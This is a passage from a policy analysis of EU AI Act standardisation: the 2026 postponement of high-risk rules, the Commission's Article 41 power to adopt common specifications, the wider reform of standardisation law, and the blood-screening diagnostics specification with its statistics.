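Member states objected mainly to the uncertainty. In written comments compiled in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Germany called harmonised standards indispensable but warned that a flexible date could prolong uncertainty. A company planning its budget in early 2026 would not have known whether it had to comply in spring or at the end of 2027. Germany preferred a fixed delay of twelve months for both groups. If the flexible date stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for adequacy and a stronger role for member states, which supervise most high-risk systems. Ireland, Estonia, Denmark and Sweden also supported fixed dates.

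*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service, reports that businesses were divided over how to set the start date. SME United, an association of small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that later became law. Small companies have more to gain from a guarantee that the standards will come first, because large ones can develop their own methods and mainly need a date to plan for.

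The flexible date would also have rewarded slow drafting. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that a company could benefit from delaying the standards until the cut-off dates. Company experts sit on JTC 21 and can use its consensus rule to slow a draft, so the risk was real, though Caroli offers no evidence that anyone had done this. With fixed dates, late standards leave companies less time to prepare but do not postpone the rules. Fixed dates discourage delay only if companies believe they will hold, and the legislators have already moved them once.

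The Council adopted its position, which included fixed dates, on 13 March 2026. Five days later, Parliament's committees chose the same dates to ensure predictability and legal certainty (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament agreed by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Union announcement of the vote). The two institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*).

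Caroli warned that putting the postponement in a larger bill was risky, because the original rules would start in August 2026 if the negotiations overran. A separate amendment changing only the dates could have passed within a couple of months. Finland complained in its comments that additions to the bill, such as new prohibited practices, were pushing adoption closer to August. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

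### The final dates and systems already on sale

The amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems and by twelve months for Annex I products. It did not postpone the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Denmark had noticed that an earlier draft would have delayed this duty too, although the Commission had already missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing them.

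The new dates also affect which systems have to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Selling one unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to put the tool on the market before August 2026 to qualify. Many AI products change often enough to lose this exemption, but a stable product could remain exempt long after the sixteen-month postponement ends.

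The regulation does not guarantee that the standards will be ready before the postponed high-risk rules apply. Estonia had suggested requiring the Commission to provide standards, common specifications and guidelines before then, but the final text expresses this expectation only in a recital, which creates no obligation. Only some guidance has a deadline in the regulation. Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027. The second date leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to adapt before the rules apply to them.

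### Standards for the AI Act and product law together

Manufacturers of regulated products with high-risk AI must satisfy two sets of rules. For instance, a company selling software that classifies moles must manage risks under both the medical devices regulation and Article 9 of the AI Act. The amendment added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", documents that help manufacturers comply with both sets of rules.

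Such a document could explain how a manufacturer can extend its ISO 14971 risk management file to cover bias and other interference with fundamental rights. The manufacturer could then use one set of tests and records for both laws. Risk management is a good candidate because prEN 18228 already uses definitions from ISO 14971.

The new paragraph calls for "standardisation deliverables", which include harmonised standards only where appropriate, so the Commission could request a document that gives no presumption of conformity. According to a recital, the deliverables should build on standards already cited under the AI Act and the product laws. EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard cited under the AI Act, so drafters could start with that subject but would have to wait for the others. The paragraph also sets no delivery date, and most joint standards will probably arrive after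 August 2028, when manufacturers must comply.

For machinery, the amendment instead removed most of the AI Act's direct application and told the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards or common specifications, a manufacturer that follows those of the AI Act gets a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements. The standards bodies therefore don't have to write separate machinery standards before the rules start, but the arrangement still depends on their finishing the standards for the AI Act.

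### Whether providers need standards to comply

The amendment's recitals justify the postponement by citing the cost of applying the rules without standards, guidance and national authorities. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. But Caroli argues that the rules can apply without standards, because standards are voluntary and providers can show compliance in other ways. In Caroli's view, the lack of a national enforcement structure was the more substantial problem, because the Act requires one.

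Caroli is right about the law. Without standards, most providers of Annex III systems can still assess themselves and sell lawfully. Most biometric systems and some regulated products would need a notified body, so a shortage of those bodies could keep a product off the market, but a missing standard alone could not. The EU has also applied the Act's duties for general-purpose models without a harmonised standard.

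The practical argument for waiting is better. A small company may know how to build a fair hiring tool but not which evidence an authority will accept, and authorities in different countries may judge the same evidence differently. Finished standards would reduce this uncertainty but probably not remove it, because providers will likely still have to decide which risk levels and error rates are acceptable.

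Austria proposed applying the rules on time and delaying only the penalties. Authorities could then have given guidance or required corrections while providers learned what was expected. This would have protected people earlier and addressed companies' fear of fines for choosing the wrong method. It would not have helped a biometrics company without an available notified body, though an exception for such cases might have solved that problem. The proposal also depended on authorities that some countries had not yet set up.

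The Commission did not compare alternatives like this in an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". Yet the legislators later debated flexible dates, fixed dates and delayed penalties, which would have had different effects on companies and the public.

### Objections to the delay

Consumer groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2025) that the wider proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That does not describe the postponement well, since small businesses also wanted the rules to wait for standards. But the public does lose protection, because for sixteen more months the AI Act does not require a company selling hiring software to examine its training data for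 bias or design the software for human oversight. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but a rejected applicant may not know that software caused the rejection.

Another criticism is that the delay solves too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problems lie in its design. The standards are meant to work across healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that works in one sector may be almost meaningless in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws. Raposo concludes that the amendment gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain", since a provider waiting for a standard in 2026 may still be waiting when the new deadline arrives.

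The criticism of general standards is persuasive, because delaying the rules does not help a hospital software company work out what error rate is acceptable. But Raposo undervalues the extra time. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal six weeks after the essay appeared, and providers will have more than a year to apply it. Sector-specific standards would also take time to write, so a legislator who agreed with Raposo's criticism might still have needed a postponement.

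### How the new dates compare with the delivery forecasts

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard that has completed the whole process, so it is the best available guide to timing. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the Commission cited it just under a year later, on 14 October 2026. The last step, from adoption in July to citation, took about three months. The table applies this pace to the other standards.

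| Standard | Latest information | Estimated citation | Time left before 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Cited | 14 October 2026 (actual) | Almost 14 months |
| Risk management | German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 | Early August 2027 | About 4 months |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Publication listed for 30 May 2027 | Around the end of August 2027 | About 3 months |
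| Transparency, human oversight, datasets, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No recorded public enquiry | Depends on when the enquiry opens | Probably little or none |

At this pace, a draft must enter public enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the Annex III rules start. For regulated products, the equivalent date is mid-August 2027. Direct publication after a successful enquiry could save up to five months, which would move the December 2026 date to as late as mid-May 2027. However, the quality management draft did not qualify for that route, and the Commission may need longer to review technical tests than it needed for company procedures.

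Even the standards that arrive before December 2027 may come too late to be very useful. The Commission's proposal would have given providers of Annex III systems six months to prepare once adequate support was available. To give them that much time before the fixed date, the Commission would have to cite the remaining standards by 2 June 2027. On these estimates, both the risk management and logging standards would miss that date. The telecoms associations wanted a year, which would have required a full set of standards by 2 December 2026. On that date, the Commission had cited only EN 18286.

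## The Commission's power to write common specifications: Article 41

If the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write the missing technical rules itself and adopt them as common specifications, but only under narrow conditions. In early December 2026 the Commission could probably meet those conditions for several of the requirements for high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose AI models, because it has never requested standards for those models. The Commission has shown no public sign of drafting a common specification for either.

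The Act defines a common specification as a set of technical specifications that provides "means to comply with certain requirements", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*. It serves the same purpose as a harmonised standard, but a public institution adopts it. The Commission has had the power to adopt common specifications since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 41 is in Section 5 and kept its original date.

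### The two conditions

Article 41(1), as published in the European Commission's *Article 41*, sets two conditions, and the Commission must meet both. First, it must have asked the European standards organisations for a harmonised standard on the requirements concerned, and that request must have failed in one of four ways:

- None of the organisations accepted the request.
- They did not deliver the standards by the deadline.
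- The standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".
- The standards do not comply with the request.

The second condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard covering those requirements and that no citation is expected "within a reasonable period". The Act does not specify how long that is.

The second condition limits the use of the fundamental rights ground. For example, JTC 21 might deliver a bias standard that covers only the bias a company considers unwanted. If the Commission notices the problem during its review, it can refuse to cite the standard and write a common specification instead. If it notices a year after citation, it would have to withdraw or restrict the reference before writing one.

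Common specifications could make restricted citations more useful. With the EN 18031 cybersecurity standards, the Commission could only exclude weak clauses, but under the AI Act it could apparently also write a better test.

Article 41 covers only the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III and the duties of general-purpose model providers in Chapter V. It does not cover quality management, so if JTC 21 had failed to finish EN 18286, the Commission could not have written a substitute, at least for the purposes of Article 17.

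Under Recital 121 of the Act, common specifications are an exceptional fallback, and the Commission should take into account any delay caused by a standard's technical complexity before contemplating one. A recital does not create a separate legal condition, but a court could use this one to interpret "reasonable period".

### Consultation and the committee vote

Before preparing a draft, the Commission must tell the committee on standards, which represents the member states under Regulation 1025/2012, that it considers the conditions fulfilled. The committee does not vote at this stage, but the notice lets governments object early.

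When drafting common specifications, the Commission must consult the advisory forum, a body of stakeholders from industry, small firms, civil society and academia. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats on it, so they can comment on a text meant to replace their own late work. The forum's advice is not binding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November. A formal consultation would have been difficult much before then. One co-chair is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and the other is from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company.

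A second committee of member-state representatives then votes under the EU's examination procedure. There are three possible results:

- **A qualified majority in favour.** At least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, support the draft. The Commission adopts it.
- **A qualified majority against.** The Commission cannot adopt the draft, but it can amend it or take it to an appeal committee.
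- **Neither majority.** The Commission may usually adopt the draft, but not if a simple majority of members opposes it or if it concerns the protection of human health or safety.

The health and safety exception could matter for AI because it would probably cover, for example, a common specification on the accuracy of diagnostic software. The Commission would then need active support from governments, not just a lack of opposition.

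### What a common specification would mean for providers

A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. Where the Act makes self-assessment depend on applying harmonised standards, common specifications also satisfy the condition. A provider that applied a full set of them to a biometric system could therefore avoid a notified body even if JTC 21 never finished its standards.

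Providers that do not follow a common specification face a heavier burden than those that do not follow a harmonised standard. Under Article 41(5), they must justify that their technical solutions meet the legal requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The Act requires no such comparison for harmonised standards, so a provider that does not follow one must show that its system meets the legal requirements, but not that it performs as well as the standard would require.

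The difference would matter most for numerical thresholds. Suppose a rule requires mole classifiers to detect at least 95% of melanomas in a prescribed test, and a company's product detects 92%. If the rule is in a harmonised standard, the company can argue that 92% is appropriate because a dermatologist checks every result. If it is in a common specification, the company must show that its product and safeguards together reach an equivalent level. The 95% threshold would then be close to a legal minimum, although the company could still choose another method.

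Common specifications are also less permanent. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding common specification or part of it under Article 41(4). Article 41 does not provide a transition period, so a company that redesigned its tests to follow a common specification in 2027 might have to adapt them to a different standard in 2028, unless the repealing act gave it time. This risk could discourage companies from investing in a common specification when they know a standard is coming.

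Member states can challenge a common specification that they think falls short of the Act by sending the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission amends the specification if it considers this appropriate. The European Parliament has no equivalent right under Article 41, although it can formally object to a harmonised standard.

### How the final text differs from the 2021 proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have given it much more freedom, letting it write common specifications whenever harmonised standards did not exist or it considered existing ones insufficient.

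| | 2021 proposal | Final Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | No standards exist, the Commission considers them insufficient, or it sees a need to address specific safety or fundamental rights concerns | A standardisation request has failed in one of the four listed ways |
| Earlier request to the standards bodies | Not necessary | Necessary |
| A standard exists for the same requirement | No obstacle if the Commission considers it insufficient | Citation prevents a common specification |
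| Consultation | Bodies and expert groups under sectoral EU law | The advisory forum |
| Scope | High-risk AI systems | High-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
| Repeal after citation of a standard | Not mentioned | Compulsory |

Under the proposal, common specifications could have competed with standards. For example, the Commission could have cited a general accuracy standard and then added stricter rules for medical software. Under the final text, the standards bodies go first, and the Commission can write common specifications only afterwards.

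An undated negotiating draft, Algolia's *Article 41*, already contains the grounds on fundamental rights and non-compliance with the request. Its presumption of conformity covers only high-risk systems, so the negotiators probably settled the conditions for those systems and later extended them to general-purpose models, which may explain why they fit these models poorly.

### Whether the Commission could act on high-risk systems now

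CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline for high-risk standards, so the Commission can easily meet the first condition by showing that its request failed. It must also show that it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

Article 41 allows common specifications only if the Commission has cited no standard "covering the requirements referred to in Section 2". It makes more sense to apply this condition to each requirement separately, since Article 41(4) provides for repealing only those parts of a common specification that a new standard covers. On that reading, the citation of EN 18286 does not prevent the Commission from writing rules on accuracy or human oversight. Read very literally, however, the condition could let one cited standard that covers part of Section 2 block common specifications on the rest of the section.

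The Commission may be able to cite the standards on risk management and logging a few months before the rules for Annex III systems start in December 2027, so it would be hard to call the wait for those standards unreasonable. The case for common specifications is stronger on transparency, human oversight, datasets, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, because the standards on those subjects will probably arrive around the time the rules start or later.

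"Reasonable" could also mean reasonable given the difficulty of the work. The Commission described the subjects in M/613 as technically complex and novel, so it could hardly claim now that complexity played no part in the delay. Under Recital 121, it should take complexity into account, but it does not have to wait indefinitely. It seems to have good reason to stop waiting if the delay leaves providers without technical rules when their obligations begin.

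The legislators seem to have expected common specifications to play some part. A recital of the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act lists the "delayed availability" of standards and common specifications among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The amendment also removed several of the Commission's other powers to adopt implementing acts, on the ground that they were not strictly necessary, but left Article 41 unchanged.

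The Commission has shown little interest in using this power. MLex's undated report *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* says officials told EU lawmakers that they were not currently considering common specifications. "Mandatory" in the title is too strong, because Article 41(5) permits alternatives. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists priorities for 2026 that include procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing new AI systems) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance.

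If the Commission waits, it could run out of time to adopt a common specification before the December 2027 start. The Commission took at least six months to produce M/613, which only asked others to write the rules. A common specification would have to contain the technical rules themselves and go through the advisory forum and a committee vote. If work began in January 2027, adoption before the autumn would be fast, and providers would still get little more notice than they can expect from the late standards.

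M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. If the Commission replaces it with a request that has a new deadline, CEN and CENELEC could argue that they have not yet missed that deadline. The Commission could reply that the earlier failure still counts, but Article 41 does not settle the point. The Commission might therefore suspend its own power to write common specifications by giving the standards bodies more time again. It could reduce this risk by setting separate, early deadlines for the most urgent subjects.

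### Why the power is unavailable for general-purpose models

All four failures in Article 41 can occur only after a standardisation request. The Commission had made no request for general-purpose models by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note, and none has become public since. The Commission therefore cannot adopt a common specification for these models.

To change this, the Commission would have to make a request and wait for it to fail. This would happen fastest if every standards organisation refused within the one-month reply period, which would meet the first condition at once. If they accepted, the Commission would normally have to wait for the deadline. The original request for high-risk standards allowed 23 months. If a similar request were made in January 2027, the Commission could not use the power until December 2028, unless the organisations delivered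 an inadequate standard earlier.

The Commission could set a much shorter deadline, as it did in M/613, but would then find it hard to argue that the standards bodies had a fair chance. Recital 121 would also weaken its case, since tests for the most capable models are at least as novel as those for high-risk systems.

Article 56 contains a simpler fallback for general-purpose models. The Commission could have issued "common rules" by implementing act, without first requesting a standard, if no code of practice had been ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. Providers have had a code since July 2025. The 2026 amendment kept a similar power for the labelling of AI-generated content. Neither provision attaches a presumption of conformity to the common rules, which may be why the legislators set fewer conditions.

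Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft implementing rules on how the Commission will evaluate general-purpose models, select independent experts and conduct proceedings that could end in a fine. These rules are not common specifications, because they regulate the Commission's own procedure and do not give providers a technical means of compliance.

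### Last resort or public alternative

Standards bodies and many companies want common specifications to remain a last resort. *Common Specifications* (2025), a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), likewise argues that harmonised standards should remain the main way to show compliance and that the Commission should use common specifications only in "well-defined exceptional cases". KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, published a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

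One reason for this caution is that the Commission may lack the expertise to write the specifications alone. Most engineers who build AI systems work for companies, and the standards committees bring them together with other interested parties. The Commission has its Joint Research Centre, but it would probably also need outside experts, many from the same companies. Supporters of a public alternative can answer that taking advice from experts is different from letting them negotiate the text. Officials also found a shortage of technical expertise in JTC 21, which weakens the claim that the existing committee has the necessary knowledge.

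Trade is another reason to prefer harmonised standards to common specifications. Kommerskollegium points to the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements, under which CEN and CENELEC can adopt standards from ISO and IEC. A manufacturer can then use much the same standard in Europe and abroad, whereas a common specification written by the Commission might apply only in the EU. This argument is good for ordinary products such as electric motors but weaker for the AI Act, because JTC 21 has already rejected the international approach to risk and written its own standards on risk and quality management.

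A common specification could also discourage the volunteers who write standards. Few companies would pay an engineer to spend three years on a draft that the Commission might replace before publication. But the volunteers already know that the Commission can refuse to cite their work. The effect probably depends on when the Commission acts. A warning before the deadline may make a committee finish sooner, but an intervention shortly before publication would waste its work.

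Corporate Europe Observatory and others object to leaving decisions about people's rights to private committees, and the case for a public alternative builds on these objections. Under this approach, the Commission would normally use common specifications for questions that are political as well as technical, without waiting for a committee to fail.

Common specifications offer more accountability than harmonised standards. The Commission often publishes draft implementing acts for comment, as it did with the procedural rules for general-purpose models, and the final text is free to read in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman can investigate how the Commission wrote a specification, but has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The Court of Justice can review the content as an act of the Commission, without first deciding how far it should control a private committee's work.

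The Commission's procedure may not be more inclusive than that of the standards bodies. Article 41 only requires the Commission to consult one stakeholder forum, whereas a draft standard normally goes to public enquiry through the national standards bodies. Kommerskollegium's brief therefore asks for clear processes that make common specifications transparent and inclusive. This is a reason to improve the Commission's procedure rather than avoid it.

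The quickest way for the Commission to write a common specification on risk management would be to copy the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, but CEN and CENELEC control the copyright in their drafts and sell the finished standards. Kommerskollegium considers the copyright question unresolved and says that common specifications must be accessible and internationally compatible. Without a licence, the Commission would have to word similar tests differently, and companies that had prepared from the draft would need to compare the two texts.

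Article 41 clearly favours the view that common specifications are a last resort, except in its ground on fundamental rights. Even that ground applies only after the standards bodies have produced an unsatisfactory text. Yet the strongest case for public rules concerns choices that a standard is likely to leave open. If the accuracy standard lets each provider set its own threshold, it may still comply fully with the Commission's request, and the Commission would then have no basis for a common specification that sets the threshold itself. The Commission has more discretion under EU law on blood-screening tests, which uses common specifications to set minimum performance.

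If the Commission took over the work from JTC 21, it would still have to work out thresholds, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject. But a public body would then be responsible for the choice. The Commission could also limit a common specification to one use, such as hiring or remote biometric identification, for which a common threshold is more plausible. For general-purpose models, every change to a test would require a new implementing act, so a fixed protocol could quickly become outdated.

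### The wider reform of common specifications

The AI Act was not the first EU product law with a power of this kind, and the Commission wants to make such powers more common. In May 2025 it proposed a regulation on digital documents and common specifications that would amend seven regulations, including those on machinery, batteries and protective equipment. A parallel directive would amend 13 directives on products such as lifts, radio equipment and measuring instruments. Both proposals belong to a simplification package called Omnibus IV, and neither would amend the AI Act.

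Kommerskollegium objected to the timing because the Commission was already planning to revise the general law on standardisation. New powers in individual product laws could create fragmentation and uncertainty shortly before the whole system changed. In its February 2026 report, Parliament's internal market committee addressed this problem by proposing that the power last only until the revised standardisation law enters into force (European Parliament, *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)*, 2026).

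Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in the spring. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records that the Council presidency's document on the deal was on the agenda for a meeting of national officials on 29 May. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a note dated 26 June, still described both texts as proposals, so neither was in force then.

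The broader revision is less advanced. According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission had planned to present it by the end of September 2026 as part of the "European Product Act", together with changes to the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance. CEN and CENELEC supported revising the three laws together, according to their *European Product Act*. The proposal for a new standardisation regulation followed in early October.

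EUbusiness reports that that proposal treats common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", so the Commission is not asking for the public alternative that critics of private standard-setting would prefer. The proposal would also widen the use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Specialist AI organisations could then help to fill a gap before the Commission had to write the rules itself. Standards developed under EU law would go into free repositories, which would remove one advantage that common specifications have over standards. It was still a proposal when SBS commented in early December.

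## A common specification that fixes the test: blood-screening diagnostics

In the EU, the manufacturer of a new laboratory test that screens blood for HIV antibodies must try it on at least 500 specimens from infected people and 5,000 from blood donors. The test must detect every infected specimen and correctly give a negative result for at least 99.5% of the donor specimens. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* sets these requirements. It is a common specification for some of the highest-risk diagnostic tests. The regulation covers tests for blood groups and for eleven infections or diseases, including HIV, hepatitis B and C, syphilis and COVID-19.

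### Why the Commission wrote the rules itself

Diagnostic tests on blood, urine and other specimens fall under Regulation 2017/746, which sorts them into classes A to D. Class D covers tests that pose a high risk to both individuals and the public. A blood bank that relies on a faulty HIV test, for example, could infect the patients who receive the blood.

Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lets the Commission adopt common specifications when no harmonised standards exist, when the existing ones are insufficient, or when there is a public health concern to address. The Commission must first consult the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities. Unlike under Article 41 of the AI Act, it does not have to wait for a standardisation request to fail. When it acted in 2022, the Commission said that there were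 no harmonised standards for certain performance requirements and that faulty class D tests posed a significant risk to public health.

The 2022 regulation updated the rules that the European Commission had set under the previous law in its *Commission Decision on common technical specifications for in vitro-diagnostic medical devices* (2002).

Manufacturers could follow the new specifications voluntarily from July 2022. Since 25 July 2024 they have had to follow them or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well, according to the European Commission's website. A test that meets the specifications is presumed to conform, but only with the performance requirements they cover. Many older tests are still on sale under transitional rules. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that a large share of diagnostic tests still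 rely on certificates or declarations under the previous law.

If the Commission has designated an EU reference laboratory for a type of class D test, that laboratory must verify the test's performance and check production batches, adding to the evidence from the manufacturer's own results, according to a Commission text published by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law.

### The evaluation of an HIV antibody test

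The following table shows the main requirements for a first-line HIV antibody test, the kind a laboratory uses before any confirmatory test. The regulation has a separate table for rapid tests.

| Group tested | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People with HIV | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 specimens | Every specimen positive |
| People in the first weeks of infection | 30 series of specimens, with at least 40 very early specimens | Sensitivity in line with the state of the art; every specimen that existing antibody tests recognise must be positive |
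| Blood donors | 5,000 | At least 99.5% negative |
| Hospital patients | 200 | No figure; the manufacturer must identify any limitations |
| People whose blood may cause false alarms, such as pregnant or recently vaccinated people | 100 | No figure |

The regulation also controls the make-up of these groups. At least 40 positive specimens must come from genetic subtypes of HIV-1 other than B, with at least three from each available subtype. At least 25 positive specimens must be no more than a day old, because storage can change a specimen. The donor specimens must be consecutive donations from at least two centres and include first-time donors, so the manufacturer cannot pick donors whose blood is unlikely to give false positives.

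Recent infections are the hardest to detect because the body takes time to produce antibodies. The manufacturer therefore tests series of specimens taken from the same people over time, starting before antibodies appear. The regulation provides only that the test should match the state of the art, and sets no number of days within which it must turn positive.

The manufacturer must also compare the new test directly with a state-of-the-art test that already carries the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. If the two disagree about a specimen, the manufacturer can use a third test, look for another marker of infection, review the patient's diagnosis or test a later specimen. These checks protect a better test from being unfairly marked wrong. For example, if a new test detected an infection three days earlier than the existing one, the result would first look like a false positive,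 but a later specimen would show that it was correct.

The text has at least one drafting flaw. It requires all "true positive" specimens to test positive, but defines a true positive as an infected specimen that the test has classified correctly, so no test could fail the requirement as written. The Commission evidently meant all specimens known to be positive.

### What a pass shows statistically

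A test that detects all 500 infected specimens could still miss some infections in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent specimens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 500 specimens the limit is 0.60%, or about 1 infection in 167. The limits for smaller groups within the sample are much higher:

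| Group | Specimens, all detected | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All infected specimens | 500 | 0.60% |
| HIV-1 | 400 | 0.75% |
| HIV-2 | 100 | 2.95% |
| HIV-1 subtypes other than B | 40 | 7.2% |
| One rare subtype | 3 | 63% |

A pass is therefore good evidence of how well a test detects HIV infections overall, but very weak evidence of how well it detects any one rare subtype. A test that missed half of all infections with such a subtype would still have a one in eight chance of detecting all three specimens.

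With this sample, a test that misses 1 infection in 100 has only a 0.7% chance of passing, while one that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 61% chance. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 infected specimens and miss none.

A specificity of 99.5% allows 25 false positives among the 5,000 donors. With exactly 25, the upper 95% limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.7%, so the true specificity could be as low as 99.3%. If a blood service used a test that just reaches 99.5% to screen a million donations, 100 of them from infected donors, it would get about 5,000 false positives, and only about 2% of its positive results would be correct. This is acceptable for screening because the laboratory can follow up with a confirmatory test. The regulation sets separate requirements for confirmatory tests, including no false positives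 among at least 200 blood donors.

These calculations assume that the specimens are a random sample of infections among the donors who will be tested. The sample is not quite random, because the manufacturer must choose positive specimens that cover different stages of disease and different subtypes, and these specimens have already tested positive on other tests. The 0.60% limit therefore applies only to infections like those in the collection. It does not cover donors infected so recently that they have no antibodies, whom an antibody test cannot detect.

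### Six conditions for a fixed test

The Commission could write this evaluation in advance because HIV antibody tests meet six conditions. If any one condition were not met, a manufacturer could not complete the evaluation or a pass would mean much less.

1. **A defined quantity to measure.** The test looks for antibodies to HIV, and the regulation defines false positives and false negatives. Two laboratories can therefore count errors in the same way.
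2. **Reference material.** Laboratories have specimens whose status they know. For some measurements they also share a physical standard. For example, tests for p24, a protein of the virus, must detect 2 international units per millilitre or less in a common reference reagent, according to the European Commission's requirements for antigen tests.
3. **An agreed threshold.** The purpose is narrow enough for experts to agree on one. A missed infection can harm the person who receives the blood, while a false alarm usually means another test and a discarded donation. That justifies requiring no misses in the sample but accepting some false positives.
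4. **A representative sample.** The required mix of subtypes and the unselected donors make the sample resemble the people the test will be used on. If all 500 infected specimens came from one hospital and one subtype, the 0.60% limit would not apply to patients elsewhere.
5. **A target that changes slowly.** HIV mutates, but a sample collected this year still resembles the infections a laboratory will see next year. If the virus changed completely every few months, the result would be out of date before the test had been on sale for long.
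6. **A test object that does not respond to being tested.** The chemicals in a test kit react in the same way whether a specimen comes from an evaluation or a patient. If the kit could recognise an evaluation and perform better in it, 500 correct results would not predict how it performs in use.

The kit meets the sixth condition, but the manufacturer does not, because it could submit an unusually good batch for evaluation. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring manufacturers to check each batch of a first-line test on at least 100 negative specimens before release, and to ensure that every batch consistently detects the relevant antibodies or antigens. Reference laboratories also test batches as an outside check.

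### Where the conditions are only partly met

Some thresholds are missing even for HIV. For tests that detect the virus's genetic material, the manufacturer must test a prescribed series of dilutions, with at least 24 repeat measurements, and calculate the concentration that the test detects 95% of the time. The regulation does not specify how low that concentration must be, only that it should reflect the state of the art. The requirement can therefore become stricter as technology improves, but a notified body has to judge whether a particular result is good enough.

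MedTech Dive reports that MedTech Europe, the industry association, objected during the consultation that some of the required specimens were very hard to source. The Commission kept those requirements. The regulation does allow for scarcity in a few places. For confirmatory tests, for example, it requires specimens of a rare hepatitis C genotype only "as far as available".

COVID-19 is the most difficult case because the virus changed so quickly. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Advice from the Medical Device Expert Panels* (2024) describes how Omicron replaced the Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta variants. A sample that was representative in early 2021 would have contained none of the variants circulating when the specifications appeared in July 2022.

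The Commission could not list future variants, so it partly replaced the fixed sample with continuing duties. Manufacturers must try each antigen test on at least three specimens of each relevant variant, which is too few to estimate a miss rate but may reveal a complete failure. Tests for the virus's genetic material must target two independent gene regions, so that a mutation in one does not necessarily cause a missed infection. After these genetic tests go on sale, their manufacturers must keep comparing the test design with newly published virus sequences and document the checks.

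The required performance is lower too. A rapid antigen test needs to detect just over 80% of at least 100 infected specimens. If it detects 81 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 72% to 88%.

By late 2024, the expert panel had concluded that COVID-19 was no longer life-threatening for the general population. The threat to life had been one of the criteria that put the tests in class D. According to MedTech Europe's *The Medical Device Coordination Group In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Classification Guidance* (2025), new guidance in March 2025 moved COVID-19 self-tests to class C and other COVID-19 tests to class B. Because Regulation 2022/1107 covers only class D, its COVID-19 figures apparently stopped applying to these tests about eight months after they became binding. The work may still be useful, since the panel said that having such specifications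 would leave regulators better prepared for a dangerous new strain.

### How the Commission updates the rules

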